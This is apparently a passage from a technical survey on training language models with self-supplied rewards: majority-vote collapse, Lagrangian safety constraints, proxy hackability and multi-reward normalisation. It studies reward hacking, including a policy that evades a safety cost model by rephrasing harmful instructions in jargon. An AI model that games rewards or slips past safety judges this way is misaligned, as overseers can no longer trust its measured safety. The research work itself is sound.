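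### Why the favourite answer wins

Majority voting has no access to the correct answer, so on any one problem it can only make the model's favourite answer more common. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out how fast this happens. Let *p_k* be the probability of the majority answer at round *k*, and β the weight of a KL penalty measured from the current policy. If training in each round runs all the way to its optimum, the new probability is

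$$p_{k+1}=\frac{p_k\,e^{1/\beta}}{p_k\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p_k}.$$

Each round multiplies the odds of the model's most common answer by the same factor, which is about 2.7 when β = 1. Suppose a model gives the wrong answer 12 in 40% of its attempts and the right answer 15 in 30%. The wrong answer rises to 64% after one round and 93% after three, while the right answer falls to 18% and then 3%. If 15 had been the most common answer, the same training would have made the model almost always right.

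Real training moves only part of the way each round. He et al. prove that the favourite's probability still converges to 1, provided that the favourite never changes and each step makes it more likely. The KL penalty does not prevent this, because the reference model moves along with the policy. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes a wrong favourite from an unlucky draw, in which the majority vote in a small sample picks an answer that isn't the model's favourite. Drawing more samples makes only the unlucky draw less likely.

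He and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a confidence reward. In 22 cases, training only raised the model's confidence in its initial answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. In the other three, two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong.

In the extreme case, a model answers "0" to every problem. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that every sample then earns full reward under majority voting, even when the answer is wrong, because all the samples agree. Under GRPO the model would also tend to keep answering "0", since it learns nothing from a group of equal scores.

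Zhang and colleagues propose to reward the reasoning as well as the final answer. After each step of a solution, their method measures the probability the model assigns to each final answer its samples reached. A solution gets a higher reward if its steps favour its own final answer early and steadily, a pattern they found more often in correct solutions. Llama-3.2-3B scored 51.2% on a mathematics test after this training, compared with 51.8% after training on correct answers. This measure is useful only if the samples reach different answers. If every sample ends in "0", each step favours "0" and the solution looks perfectly consistent. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a bonus for less predictable steps, to keep the answers varied.

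### Collapse in long training runs

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems with five self-supplied rewards, and compared majority voting with training on the correct answers. At first, majority voting matched or beat training on the correct answers. Later, its reward kept rising while accuracy on the test problems fell. The researchers varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of samples for each reward, but performance eventually got worse under nearly every setting. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

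The rewards failed in different ways:

| Reward | What earns a high score | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Matching the most common final answer | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-word probabilities far from uniform | Gradual decline |
| Probability | A high product of word probabilities | Very short answers |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log probability | Repetition |
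| Token-level entropy | A narrow spread over possible next words | Repetition |

The formulas explain the last three. If every word has a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.59 for a five-word answer and 0.35 for a ten-word answer, so the model can raise its reward by writing less. Averaging removes the advantage of short answers but rewards repetition. Once a phrase has appeared several times, the model can predict its next appearance almost perfectly, so each repetition raises the average. Majority voting and self-certainty lasted longest, and neither had collapsed after one pass through the data.

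*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that majority voting produced lasting gains only in Qwen models with extra mathematical pretraining. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science questions at first, then collapsed after 500 steps as the policy converged towards a single output. Training with self-certainty as the reward ended in collapse in every setting tested.

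Training before reinforcement learning affected how much majority voting helped. Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 43,500 mathematics problems, using either full reasoning or only final solutions. Majority voting then improved the model trained on full reasoning, and improved it more if the model had first been trained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. It did not produce substantial gains in the model trained on solutions alone. This fits the account of He and colleagues, in which the outcome depends on how often the answers the model initially favours are correct.

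As with STaR, average accuracy can hide losses on individual problems. Gupta and Joshi cite work by Lin and co-authors on majority voting in three models. The models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7%, while average accuracy held steady or rose.

### Correct rewards from wrong labels

Majority voting can work on hard problems even though it rewards the most common answer when that answer is wrong. When Zuo and colleagues began training on AIME 2024, only 37% of the majority labels were correct, but 92% of the individual rewards matched those an answer key would have given.

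Suppose a model attempts a problem ten times and gets it wrong every time. Three of the answers are 12, and the other seven all differ. The vote makes 12 the label, so the three 12s are wrongly rewarded and the other seven answers correctly earn nothing. Seven of the ten rewards are therefore right even though the label is wrong. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". *TR-ICRL* (2026) found the same effect in a method that gives the model feedback in its prompt. On AIME 2024, 16.56% of the labels and 71.71% of the rewards were correct.

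However, counting correct rewards makes the signal look better than it is. With the right label, all ten answers would score 0 and the model would learn nothing from this problem. With the label chosen by vote, each answer of 12 gets an advantage of +1.53 and each of the others gets −0.65, so training moves the model towards 12. If two of the seven other answers were right, the result would be worse, because they would also get −0.65 and training would make them less likely.

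The protection also depends on the wrong answers being scattered. When the label is wrong and no sample is right, the share of correct rewards is one minus the most common answer's share of the samples. Before training, that answer made up only 16.6% of the samples in the AIME experiment, which would leave about 83% of the rewards correct on such a problem. If training concentrates 90% of the samples on the same wrong answer, only 10% of the rewards are correct. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a cycle in which rewarding a popular wrong answer makes it still more popular. Gupta and Joshi report that in one run by He and colleagues, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps.

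### Errors that cancel across a batch

The scattering of wrong answers explains why many rewards are correct, but not why the incorrect ones do so little damage at first. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue that the effect of rewards has to be examined across a whole batch of problems, because training adds up the changes suggested by every problem in the batch and applies them to a single set of weights. With 64 to 128 problems in a batch, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, so a wrong label has little effect on how the model answers the problem it belongs to.

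Wrong labels do more damage when their errors point in the same direction. If 100 wrong labels each add an error of size 1, the total error is about 10 when the directions are unrelated and 100 when they are all the same. The useful part of the signal has a shared direction, so it grows faster than unrelated errors as the batch gets larger.

Wilson and colleagues used five Qwen and Llama models to compare the updates that majority labels and correct labels produce from the same answers. They measured how closely the updates' directions matched with the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. After correction for sampling noise, the cosine was 1 within the margin of error for every model. They then deliberately flipped some of the correct rewards. Flipping 20% at random left the cosine at about 1, but flipping 20% by a rule based on answer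 length cut it to 0.29. Flipping about 31% by that rule made the cosine slightly negative.

Two experiments cast doubt on the convergence proof's assumption that the model's favourite answer never changes. Wilson et al. trained Qwen3-4B-Base with majority voting and tested it on problems outside the training set. Of 66 hard problems on which the model's majority answer was originally wrong, 13 had a correct majority after 20 steps, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. He et al. saw a similar effect in a very small experiment. They trained a model on single problems for which the reward mostly favoured wrong answers, and its answers to two other problems went from wrong to right. But training directly on those two problems had also corrected the answers, so they were favourable test cases.

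Even so, training with correct labels worked better. On MATH-500, the accuracy of the majority answer over 64 samples rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with voting and to 84.5% with the answer key. Single-attempt accuracy differed much less, rising 23.7 points with voting and 26.2 points with the answer key. Training on the vote had mostly taught the model to give in one attempt the answer it would previously have reached by voting.

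The two accounts also cover different stages of training. Wilson and colleagues trained for 26 steps and used less than a quarter of their 29,000 problems, whereas the most stable run by He and colleagues collapsed after about four passes through the data. Errors in the shorter experiment were already accumulating slightly faster than unrelated errors would. Wilson and colleagues expect the cancellation to fail when a model revisits the same problems until its errors build up, or when many problems involve the same misconception. Answering "0" to every problem would be a shared error of this kind.

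Confidence rewards have less of this protection because they favour one style of answer everywhere. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the cosine for a self-certainty reward was 0.90, or 0.97 after correcting for answer length. On the two Llama models, the corrected figure was only 0.76 to 0.79.

### How much outside checking prevents collapse

Majority voting goes wrong because nothing outside the model can overrule the vote. Gupta and Joshi review several attempts to add a small amount of outside evidence. One, JURY-RL, takes the model's majority answer and tests it with Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. One of three models averaged 35.40 over nine benchmarks after training with JURY-RL, compared with 35.56 after training with correct answers. The check can fail because software must first translate each answer into a formal statement, and the whole procedure has a precision of 84.5%.

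A few human labels can also be enough if they go to the right problems. Wang and co-authors found that supplying correct answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when they chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random. This makes sense because a label that corrects a confident wrong majority helps far more than one that confirms an answer the model already gets right.

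Even a poor verifier can be useful. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* gives extra weight in the vote to answers that pass a check with an outside tool. The verifier's precision was only 25% to 39%, but weighted voting beat plain voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Discarding the answers that failed the check made results worse. With weighting, a correct answer that wrongly fails the check can still win if it has a large majority, but discarding removes it from the vote.

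These results don't establish 20% as a safe minimum. Egashira and co-authors trained models on arithmetic with a verifier that wrongly accepted any answer containing a certain feature. When they replaced it with a perfect verifier at every tenth step, learning was delayed rather than permanently stalled. To prevent a complete collapse, they needed the perfect verifier at every second step, and the model still kept producing the feature. The experiment did not involve voting, but it suggests that how much checking is needed depends on how easily the policy can find and repeat the error.

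Methods that stabilise training without outside evidence, such as keeping the model's answers varied, can postpone collapse but cannot correct errors that the model makes consistently.

### What agreement says about truth after training

Before training, agreement among a model's answers is useful evidence that they are right. Training on a majority-vote reward weakens this evidence, because the model can learn to make its answers agree without making them right. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, the average majority-vote reward started 0.09 above accuracy. The gap grew to 0.15 in the run trained on votes and stayed between 0.09 and 0.10 in the run trained on correct answers.

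A model's answers can agree more without becoming much more accurate, even when the reward is based on known correct answers. In the run with the answer key, the most common answer's share of the vote rose from 38% to 55% over 26 steps. That answer was correct for 34% of the problems at the start and 37% at the end, fluctuating in between, so the growing consensus was mostly not a sign of growing knowledge. Keeping agreement out of the reward avoids one cause of false consensus, but developers still have to check the most common answers against known ones as the model changes.

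Rewarding confidence affects honesty about uncertainty more directly. In the trivia experiment by Sumit and colleagues, confidence drifted upwards even though it wasn't rewarded. An entropy or probability reward deliberately pushes it up, because an answer scores lower when the model spreads its probability over several possibilities, even if the evidence is divided. Rewards that score stated confidence against known answers avoid this because they can penalise confident mistakes.

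Majority voting also handles abstention badly. If seven of ten samples name the same wrong city and the other three are abstentions, the seven earn the reward and training makes abstention less likely. If most samples are abstentions, abstention earns the reward, even on a question that the model could have answered. Voting may also work less well on factual questions than on the mathematics problems used in most of these experiments. It worked on AIME because wrong answers to competition problems are often scattered, but a popular misconception can produce the same false answer often enough to win the vote.

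## Theory of weighted sums and constraints

A developer who adds outside checks on truthfulness or harm gets several scores for each answer, but a training update can move the model in only one direction. In theory, weighted sums and constraints can lead to almost the same policies. The two methods differ in what the developer must specify and in how they respond when the model changes.

### Pareto-optimal policies

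Let *R*(π) be the average task reward of a policy π and *S*(π) its average safety score, both taken over all prompts and the answers the policy samples. (A truthfulness score would add a third average without changing the argument.) A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other available policy is at least as good on every average and better on at least one. There are usually many such policies, ranging from unsafe to overcautious, and the definition does not rank them.

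The weighted-sum objective chooses among them by putting a price on each aim:

$$\max_\pi\; w_R R(\pi)+w_S S(\pi).$$

If both weights are positive, any policy that maximises the sum is Pareto-optimal, because a policy that improved one average without lowering the other would have a higher sum. The constrained objective sets a minimum level *s* for safety instead:

$$\max_\pi\; R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad S(\pi)\ge s.$$

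A cap on harm is the same kind of limit with the sign reversed.

Suppose a model can respond to risky requests in three ways. Full compliance scores 1 for the task and 0 for safety, refusal scores 0 for the task and 1 for safety, and partial help scores 0.45 on both. If the task has weight *w* and safety has weight 1 − *w*, the weighted sum is *w* for full compliance, 1 − *w* for refusal and 0.45 for partial help. Partial help never has the highest sum, because at least one of *w* and 1 − *w* is always 0.5 or more.

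If the model must always give the same response, partial help is Pareto-optimal, since compliance is less safe and refusal is less useful. But a policy can choose between responses at random. A model that complies half the time and refuses half the time averages 0.5 on usefulness and safety, which beats partial help on both. It also meets a minimum of 0.45 on average safety, although half its answers are wholly unsafe.

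### From a limit to a moving weight

The update rule for a Lagrange multiplier comes from the Lagrangian, which adds the constraint to the objective with a weight λ:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=R(\pi)+\lambda\,(S(\pi)-s),\qquad \lambda\ge 0.$$

Suppose the developer chooses the policy and an opponent then chooses the multiplier λ to minimize *L*. If the policy meets the limit, the second term cannot be negative, so the opponent's best choice is λ = 0, which leaves *R*(π). If the policy does not meet the limit, the opponent can make *L* as low as they like by raising λ. The developer's best policy against this opponent therefore solves the constrained problem.

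Training algorithms reverse the order. For a fixed λ, maximising *L* means maximising *R* + λ*S*, an ordinary weighted sum that GRPO or a similar method can handle. The slope of *L* with respect to λ is *S*(π) − *s*, so a small downhill step of size η gives the rule for the multiplier:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\bigl(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(s-S(\pi))\bigr).$$

The algorithm alternates between improving the policy at the current λ and updating λ from the measured average safety. If the lower limit on safety is 0.45, the measured safety is 0.30 and the step size is 0.1, λ rises by 0.015. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes the multiplier as a kind of memory because it adds up past shortfalls.

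The moving weight is useful in a self-training loop because the extra task reward from harmful answers can change from round to round. Suppose that in the first round a harmful answer earns 0.3 more task reward than a harmless one, so a fixed penalty of 0.5 outweighs the gain. If the model later finds a harmful shortcut that earns 0.8 more, the same penalty is too small. A multiplier would rise past 0.8 even if nobody noticed the shortcut, as long as the safety score reflects the harm.

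### When a limit and a weight coincide

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved that, under three conditions, reversing the order of the two choices does not change the best achievable value. The rewards must be bounded, the policy must be free to randomise, and at least one policy must be strictly feasible, meaning that it exceeds the limit rather than just meeting it. The constrained optimum then also maximises *R* + λ\**S* for some fixed λ\*.

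The proof relies on mixing policies. If one policy averages (1, 0) and another averages (0, 1), mixing them can reach any point on the line between them. More generally, mixing fills any dents in the frontier, the curve that shows the highest task reward available at each level of safety. A frontier without dents has a supporting line at every point, and the slope of that line gives the weight. In the example, the frontier is the straight line from compliance to refusal, and partial help lies below it. With a limit of 0.45, the best policy complies 55% of the time and refuses 45%, and λ\* is 1.

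The strictly feasible policy also limits how large λ\* can be. *Sample-Efficient Constrained Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024) gives an upper bound on λ\* that is inversely proportional to the margin by which that policy beats the limit. Refusal beats the limit by 0.55 and task reward ranges from 0 to 1, so λ\* is at most 1/0.55, or about 1.8. If a multiplier keeps climbing well past such a bound, either no policy can meet the limit or training is failing to find one that does.

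A neural network can represent only some policies, so the equivalence is no longer exact. Paternain and colleagues show that the resulting gap is small if the network can closely approximate any policy. *ConstrainedSQL* (2025), which trains models to write database queries using GRPO with a multiplier, reaches a similar conclusion. These results concern the best policy the network could represent, which training may not find.

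Even with a perfect network, knowing the right fixed weight may not be enough to find the right policy. At λ = 1, compliance and refusal both score 1, so a model that always complies gets the same weighted sum as the 55/45 mix but breaks the limit. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the constrained optimum always maximises the weighted sum at λ\*, but other policies that maximise it may violate the constraint.

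A KL penalty breaks such ties. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, give the best policy for a fixed λ and a penalty of weight β:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{task}}(x,y)+\lambda\,r_{\text{safe}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Each value of the multiplier λ now has a single best policy. If the reference model gives the three responses equal probability and β is 0.1, a multiplier of 0.98 brings average safety to 0.45. The model then complies 46% of the time, refuses 38% and gives partial help 16%. Lowering the multiplier to 0.90 cuts average safety to 0.30. A developer setting the weight by hand would have to find the right value by trial and error, and search again when the model changed.

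### Why the final model can miss the limit

Without a KL penalty, training on the example never settles. While λ is below 1, compliance has the highest weighted score, so the model complies, safety drops to 0 and λ rises. Once λ passes 1, the model switches to refusal and λ falls. The run can meet the limit on average even though no single version of the model does. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues observed this in a simulated agent that had to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions. Its policy was still switching after 400,000 practice runs.

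Li and colleagues show that the two updates can move away from the solution. In the simplest such problem, with one variable for each side, every step multiplies the distance to the solution by √(1 + α²σ²), where α is the step size and σ measures how strongly the variables interact. With α = 0.1 and σ = 1, the distance grows by 0.5% per step and is about 145 times as large after 1,000 steps. In *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri (2025) also lists oscillation and weak enforcement of limits as common faults of Lagrangian methods.

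Many older guarantees apply to the average of all the policies visited during training, but developers deploy the last one. In a self-training loop, that policy also generates the next batch of training data. Li and colleagues propose an "optimistic" method that predicts the next update for both the policy and the multiplier and corrects for it. They prove that the last policy then converges to the optimum if training can choose any policy. For a neural network, they prove only that it comes close, with a remaining gap that depends on estimation error and on what the network can represent. Developers still need to test whether the model they intend to deploy stays within the limit.

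### Limits on averages, single answers and confidence

The 55/45 mix is the correct solution to the constrained problem, so its unsafe answers are the fault of the limit, not of the algorithm. Other kinds of limit lead to different policies in the same example:

| Rule for safety | Best policy | Average task score | Wholly unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average is at least 0.45 | 55% compliance, 45% refusal | 0.55 | 55% |
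| At most 5% of answers score below 0.45 | 5% compliance, 95% partial help | 0.48 | 5% |
| The worst tenth of answers averages at least 0.45 | Always partial help | 0.45 | 0% |
| Every answer scores at least 0.45 | Always partial help | 0.45 | 0% |
| Safety has strict priority | Always refusal | 0 | 0% |

*Safe RLHF* (2023), an influential method for training with a separate cost model, starts from a limit on the cost of every response and relaxes it to a limit on the average cost, which is easier to optimise. Under an average limit, safe answers can offset unsafe ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a model's answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5, where anything above 0 is unsafe. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit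 of 0 even though the second answer is unsafe.

Applying the limit to each prompt separately would catch this case, but not a model that randomly complies or refuses on every prompt. Peng and colleagues apply the limit to each answer and penalise only the amount by which it exceeds the limit, so a very safe answer cannot offset an unsafe one. The two costs become 0 and 5, with an average excess of 2.5.

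The same idea applies to the three responses. If the penalty is λ times the shortfall below 0.45, compliance scores 1 − 0.45λ, partial help scores 0.45 and refusal scores 0. Partial help scores highest once λ exceeds about 1.22, so a weighted sum can select it if the sum weights shortfalls instead of average safety.

An average excess can never be less than zero, so no policy can stay below the stricter limit of zero, and the theorem by Paternain and colleagues no longer applies. Standard language models also give every possible answer a nonzero probability, so training alone cannot rule out an unsafe answer. In the method of Peng and colleagues, the penalty weight rises whenever a batch contains unsafe answers, until it reaches a preset maximum, and it never falls.

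Peng and colleagues compared a limit on average cost with a limit on the cost of each answer, using Llama3.2-3B. The cost model classed 41.59% of answers as safe before training, 76.74% after training with the average limit, and 91.46% after training with the per-answer limit. With the average limit, the average cost was −6.92, well below the limit of 0, even though almost a quarter of the answers exceeded 0.

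A limit that holds "with high probability" can mean two things. It may restrict the share of harmful answers, as in the example in *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), where the probability of causing harm is at most 5%. It may also describe how confident developers are, given limited test data, that the model meets some other limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) provides the second kind of guarantee, but the limit itself is still on an average.

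Suppose developers test the even mix of compliance and refusal on 400 held-out prompts and find an average safety of 0.50. The scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, so the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is about 0.46. The model meets a lower limit of 0.45 even though half its answers are wholly unsafe. With only 100 prompts, the lower end would be about 0.42 and the same model would fail. Testing on more prompts gives developers a more precise estimate of the average but doesn't make the individual answers safer.

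The overall risk of passing a model that breaks the limit also grows with the number of rounds. If each round has a 5% chance of passing such a model, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 20 rounds is 64%. Keeping the overall risk below 5% would require a chance of no more than about 0.25% per round.

Two further limits target the worst answers directly. Conditional value at risk, which *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) uses for training, is the average score of the worst fraction of answers. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) proposes comparing the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference policy and requiring that the new policy exceed any given cost threshold no more often than the reference does. This prevents the model from becoming less safe than the reference, but it doesn't help if the reference is unsafe.

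### Strict priority

A developer can also rank the aims instead of weighting them. Under strict priority, or lexicographic ordering, the developer always prefers the safer answer and uses task reward only to break ties. No task gain can then offset a loss of safety, but in the example this rule selects refusal every time, which is useless to the person asking. With real-valued safety scores, exact ties are rare, so tiny differences that may be measurement noise would decide almost every comparison.

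A more workable version treats all answers above a safety threshold as equally safe and ranks them by task reward. With a threshold of 0.45, partial help ranks above refusal because both are safe enough and partial help is more useful. The method of Peng and colleagues comes close to this. It optimises only helpfulness for answers that meet the limit, and balances helpfulness against harm for the others. This is not a strict ordering, because helpfulness still counts for unsafe answers.

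A weighted sum can give safety strict priority over task performance if safety scores are discrete. If task reward ranges from 0 to 1 and any two different safety scores are at least 0.01 apart, any safety weight above 100 ensures that the safer answer gets the higher total reward. If safety scores are continuous, no finite weight guarantees this.

### When a proxy can be hacked

These objectives all take the scores at face value. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when it is safe to optimise a proxy. Let *J* be the average reward of a policy. A proxy and a true reward are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ for which

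$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi)>J_{\text{true}}(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)<J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi').$$

A proxy reward and a true reward are unhackable if there is no pair of policies π and π′ such that moving from π to π′ would raise the proxy and lower the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate hackability with a cleaning robot whose owner values three rooms equally. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable, because whenever one set of clean rooms scores higher than another, it is worth at least as much to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more.

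Their main theorem covers any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that one can start from some policy in the set, change all its action probabilities slightly in any direction, and stay within the set. Two rewards that each vary over such a set are unhackable only if they rank all its policies in exactly the same order. A designer with such an unhackable proxy would therefore already have the correct ranking of every policy in the set. The result also holds when only near-optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered, because those sets contain open sets too.

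The robot's safe proxy is consistent with the theorem because the robot either cleans a room or does not, with no randomisation. Randomising between options adds comparisons that a proxy can get wrong. Suppose an excellent answer is worth 2, an adequate one 1 and a bad one 0, and a pass/fail grader gives them 1, 1 and 0. The grader never ranks a worse answer above a better one. But a model whose answers are 60% excellent and 40% bad has a true average of 1.2 and a pass rate of 0.6, while a model that always gives adequate answers has a true average of 1.0 and a pass rate of 1. Training on the pass rate could therefore turn the better model into the worse one. This proxy is hackable because the model can mix answers, which is also why weights and limits are equivalent.

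For finite sets of policies, Skalse and colleagues proved that every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the proof needs an extra condition, which rules out sets whose policies differ along only one dimension of behaviour, and proved the main theorem in a different way. The finite result guarantees that such a proxy exists, but not that it is useful or that anyone can find it.

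The theorems assume finite numbers of states and actions and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. Text of limited length fits these assumptions if the state includes everything written so far. Even a network with billions of parameters has far fewer parameters than there are possible texts, so the set of policies it can represent need not contain an open set. Skalse and colleagues show that only some infinite policy sets that contain no open set allow unhackable proxies.

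The definition is also very strict. A single reversal makes a pair of rewards hackable, even if the loss is tiny or training would never find it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the requirement "clearly too restrictive", and Skalse and colleagues themselves suggest ignoring reversals below a certain size. If a proxy is never wrong by more than *c* on any answer, then any loss of true reward from a policy that improves the proxy score must be less than 2*c*. But *c* has to cover every answer the policy might learn to give, including answers nobody has checked. The theorem shows that a rising proxy score cannot by itself prove improvement, but it does not show how often training lowers true reward. Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers should restrict the available policies or limit how hard they optimise.

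### Capping the task reward

One way to limit optimisation is to constrain the reward itself. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) note that raising a reward model's score improves answers up to a point, which they call the proxy point, and then makes them worse. They use constraints to bring each reward up to its proxy point and hold it there.

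Their experiment used GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward compared the wording of each reply with a reference reply, and the other checked whether the two had the same intent, such as informing or asking. In place of human judgement, the researchers used an evaluation score that averaged other automatic measures of text quality and diversity. When they trained on either reward alone, this score rose and then fell. The reward values that gave the highest evaluation score were different when the two rewards were combined, so developers cannot safely set the cap on each reward separately.

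Several versions of the method make closeness to the original model the main objective and treat the rewards as targets. If a reward is below its target, its multiplier rises and training pushes the reward up. If the target is an exact value, the multiplier can also become negative and push the reward back down. Moskovitz and colleagues report that the constraints improved evaluation performance. Their test used a small model and automatic evaluation, so it is now mostly of historical interest. However, *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) used the method as a baseline with a learned reward model.

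Setting the cap requires a trusted measure to find the point where the reward stops being useful. Moskovitz and colleagues either fit a surface to results from several training runs or search for the point during a single run, and both methods use the evaluation score repeatedly. In a self-training loop, the point may also move as the model learns to write different kinds of answers, so a cap from the first round could be wrong by the fifth. A cap on average reward also doesn't limit the reward for individual answers. If the cap is 0.5, a model can meet it with half its answers at 1, where the reward may be misleading, and half at 0.

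### Measured cost and true harm

A constraint on harm also depends on a proxy, the cost model. For any policy,

$$\text{true average harm}=\text{measured average cost}+\text{average measurement error}.$$

The average is taken over the policy's own answers, so training can change the error as well as the cost. Suppose a cost model recognises harmful instructions in plain language but misses them in technical jargon. Under a constraint, the multiplier penalises harmful answers in plain language, while the task reward still favours compliance. The policy can avoid the penalty and keep the reward by switching to jargon. The measured cost then falls to the limit and the multiplier stops rising, but the policy is as harmful as before.

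A confidence test with the same cost model would not reveal the problem, because the guarantee from Chittepu and colleagues applies to the measured cost. A different judge might reveal it. Peng and colleagues also had GPT-4 assess their Llama models, and it rated 45.91% of answers safe under the average limit and 68.60% under the limit on each answer, compared with 76.74% and 91.46% for the cost model. Much of this difference does not come from training, because GPT-4 judged answers to a different set of prompts and had already rated the starting model about 20 points lower than the cost model did. But the gap grew to 31 points under the average limit and 23 under the limit on each answer, as one would expect if training had partly exploited the cost model. The theorems on constraints do not bound the cost model's error, because that error depends on which answers the policy learns to give.

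## Experiments on several rewards in one update

A reward can appear in a weighted sum and have no effect on training, although the theory of weighted sums assumes that each reward influences training in proportion to its weight. Suppose a model writes four answers to a question. Two earn 1 for the task and 0.80 for truthfulness, and the other two earn 0 for the task and 0.90 for truthfulness. The totals are 1.80, 1.80, 0.90 and 0.90. GRPO turns these into advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as it would if the developer deleted the truthfulness reward.

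### When two aims count no more than one

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDPO* that information also gets lost when an answer satisfies several aims at once. For example, with two answers and two yes-or-no rewards, the totals are 0 and 1 if one answer meets neither aim and the other meets one, and 0 and 2 if the better answer meets both. GRPO produces advantages of −1 and +1 in both cases, so the better answer gets the same advantage whether it meets one aim or both.

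Information is lost between groups. Within a group of three answers with totals of 0, 1 and 2, the advantages are −1.22, 0 and +1.22, so the answer that meets both aims still ranks highest. But training adds up the updates from many questions, and a pair of answers in which the better answer meets both aims has no more influence on the combined update than a pair in which the better answer meets only one aim.

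The remedy that Liu and colleagues propose, GDPO, normalises each reward separately within the group and then adds the results:

$$A_i=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i}-\operatorname{mean}(r_{k,1},\ldots,r_{k,G})}{\operatorname{std}(r_{k,1},\ldots,r_{k,G})}.$$

Here *r*ₖ,ᵢ is the score of answer *i* on reward *k*, and *w*ₖ is the weight of that reward. With every weight set to 1, totals of 0 and 1 still give advantages of −1 and +1, but totals of 0 and 2 now give −2 and +2. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole batch of questions so they do not grow as developers add rewards.

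Normalising each reward separately makes its influence independent of its numerical scale, which is not always an improvement. In the example with four answers, the truthfulness scores of 0.80 and 0.90 become −1 and +1 and completely cancel the task reward. Cancelling it may be reasonable if the gap reflects a real difference in truthfulness, but not if the gap is noise from the judge.

GDPO also recovers less of the training signal than Liu and colleagues suggest. In their example, two answers meet only the first aim and a third meets only the second. Each answer's total reward is 1, so GRPO's advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing. With equal weights, GDPO's advantages are also zero, although Liu and colleagues state that they would be nonzero. The first reward becomes +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41, the second becomes −0.71, −0.71 and +1.41, and the two sum to zero for every answer.

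In their main test of normalisation, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call software tools, with one reward for making the right call and another for following the required output format. Averaged over five runs, GDPO reached 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct format, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. They also tried a simpler fix, which subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. This distinguishes a group with total rewards of 0 and 1 from a group with totals of 0 and 2, but the resulting models followed the format 0% of the time. One likely reason is that correctness scores ranged from −3 to 3 and format scores only from 0 to 1, so without the division, differences in format led to small updates.

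### Rewards that are easy to earn

Two rewards with equal influence on the update can still rise at different rates, because one may be much easier to raise. Liu and colleagues trained models on competition mathematics with one reward for correct answers and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. A 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model earned almost the full length reward within about 100 steps under both GRPO and GDPO, while its correctness fell at first. For a 7-billion-parameter version, cutting the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often answers ran over the limit, but cutting it to 0.25 had a clear effect.

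A conditional reward worked better. The model received the length reward only if its answer was also correct, so a short wrong answer received no reward. With any positive weights, a correct answer then scores higher than a wrong one in the same group. This resembles strict priority, but answers often tie on correctness, so the length reward still has an effect. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024.

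| Training | Correct (%) | Over 4,000 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 85.6 |
| GRPO | 50.2 | 2.1 |
| GDPO | 53.1 | 0.2 |
| GRPO, conditional length reward | 53.3 | 29.2 |
| GDPO, conditional length reward | 57.7 | 12.3 |

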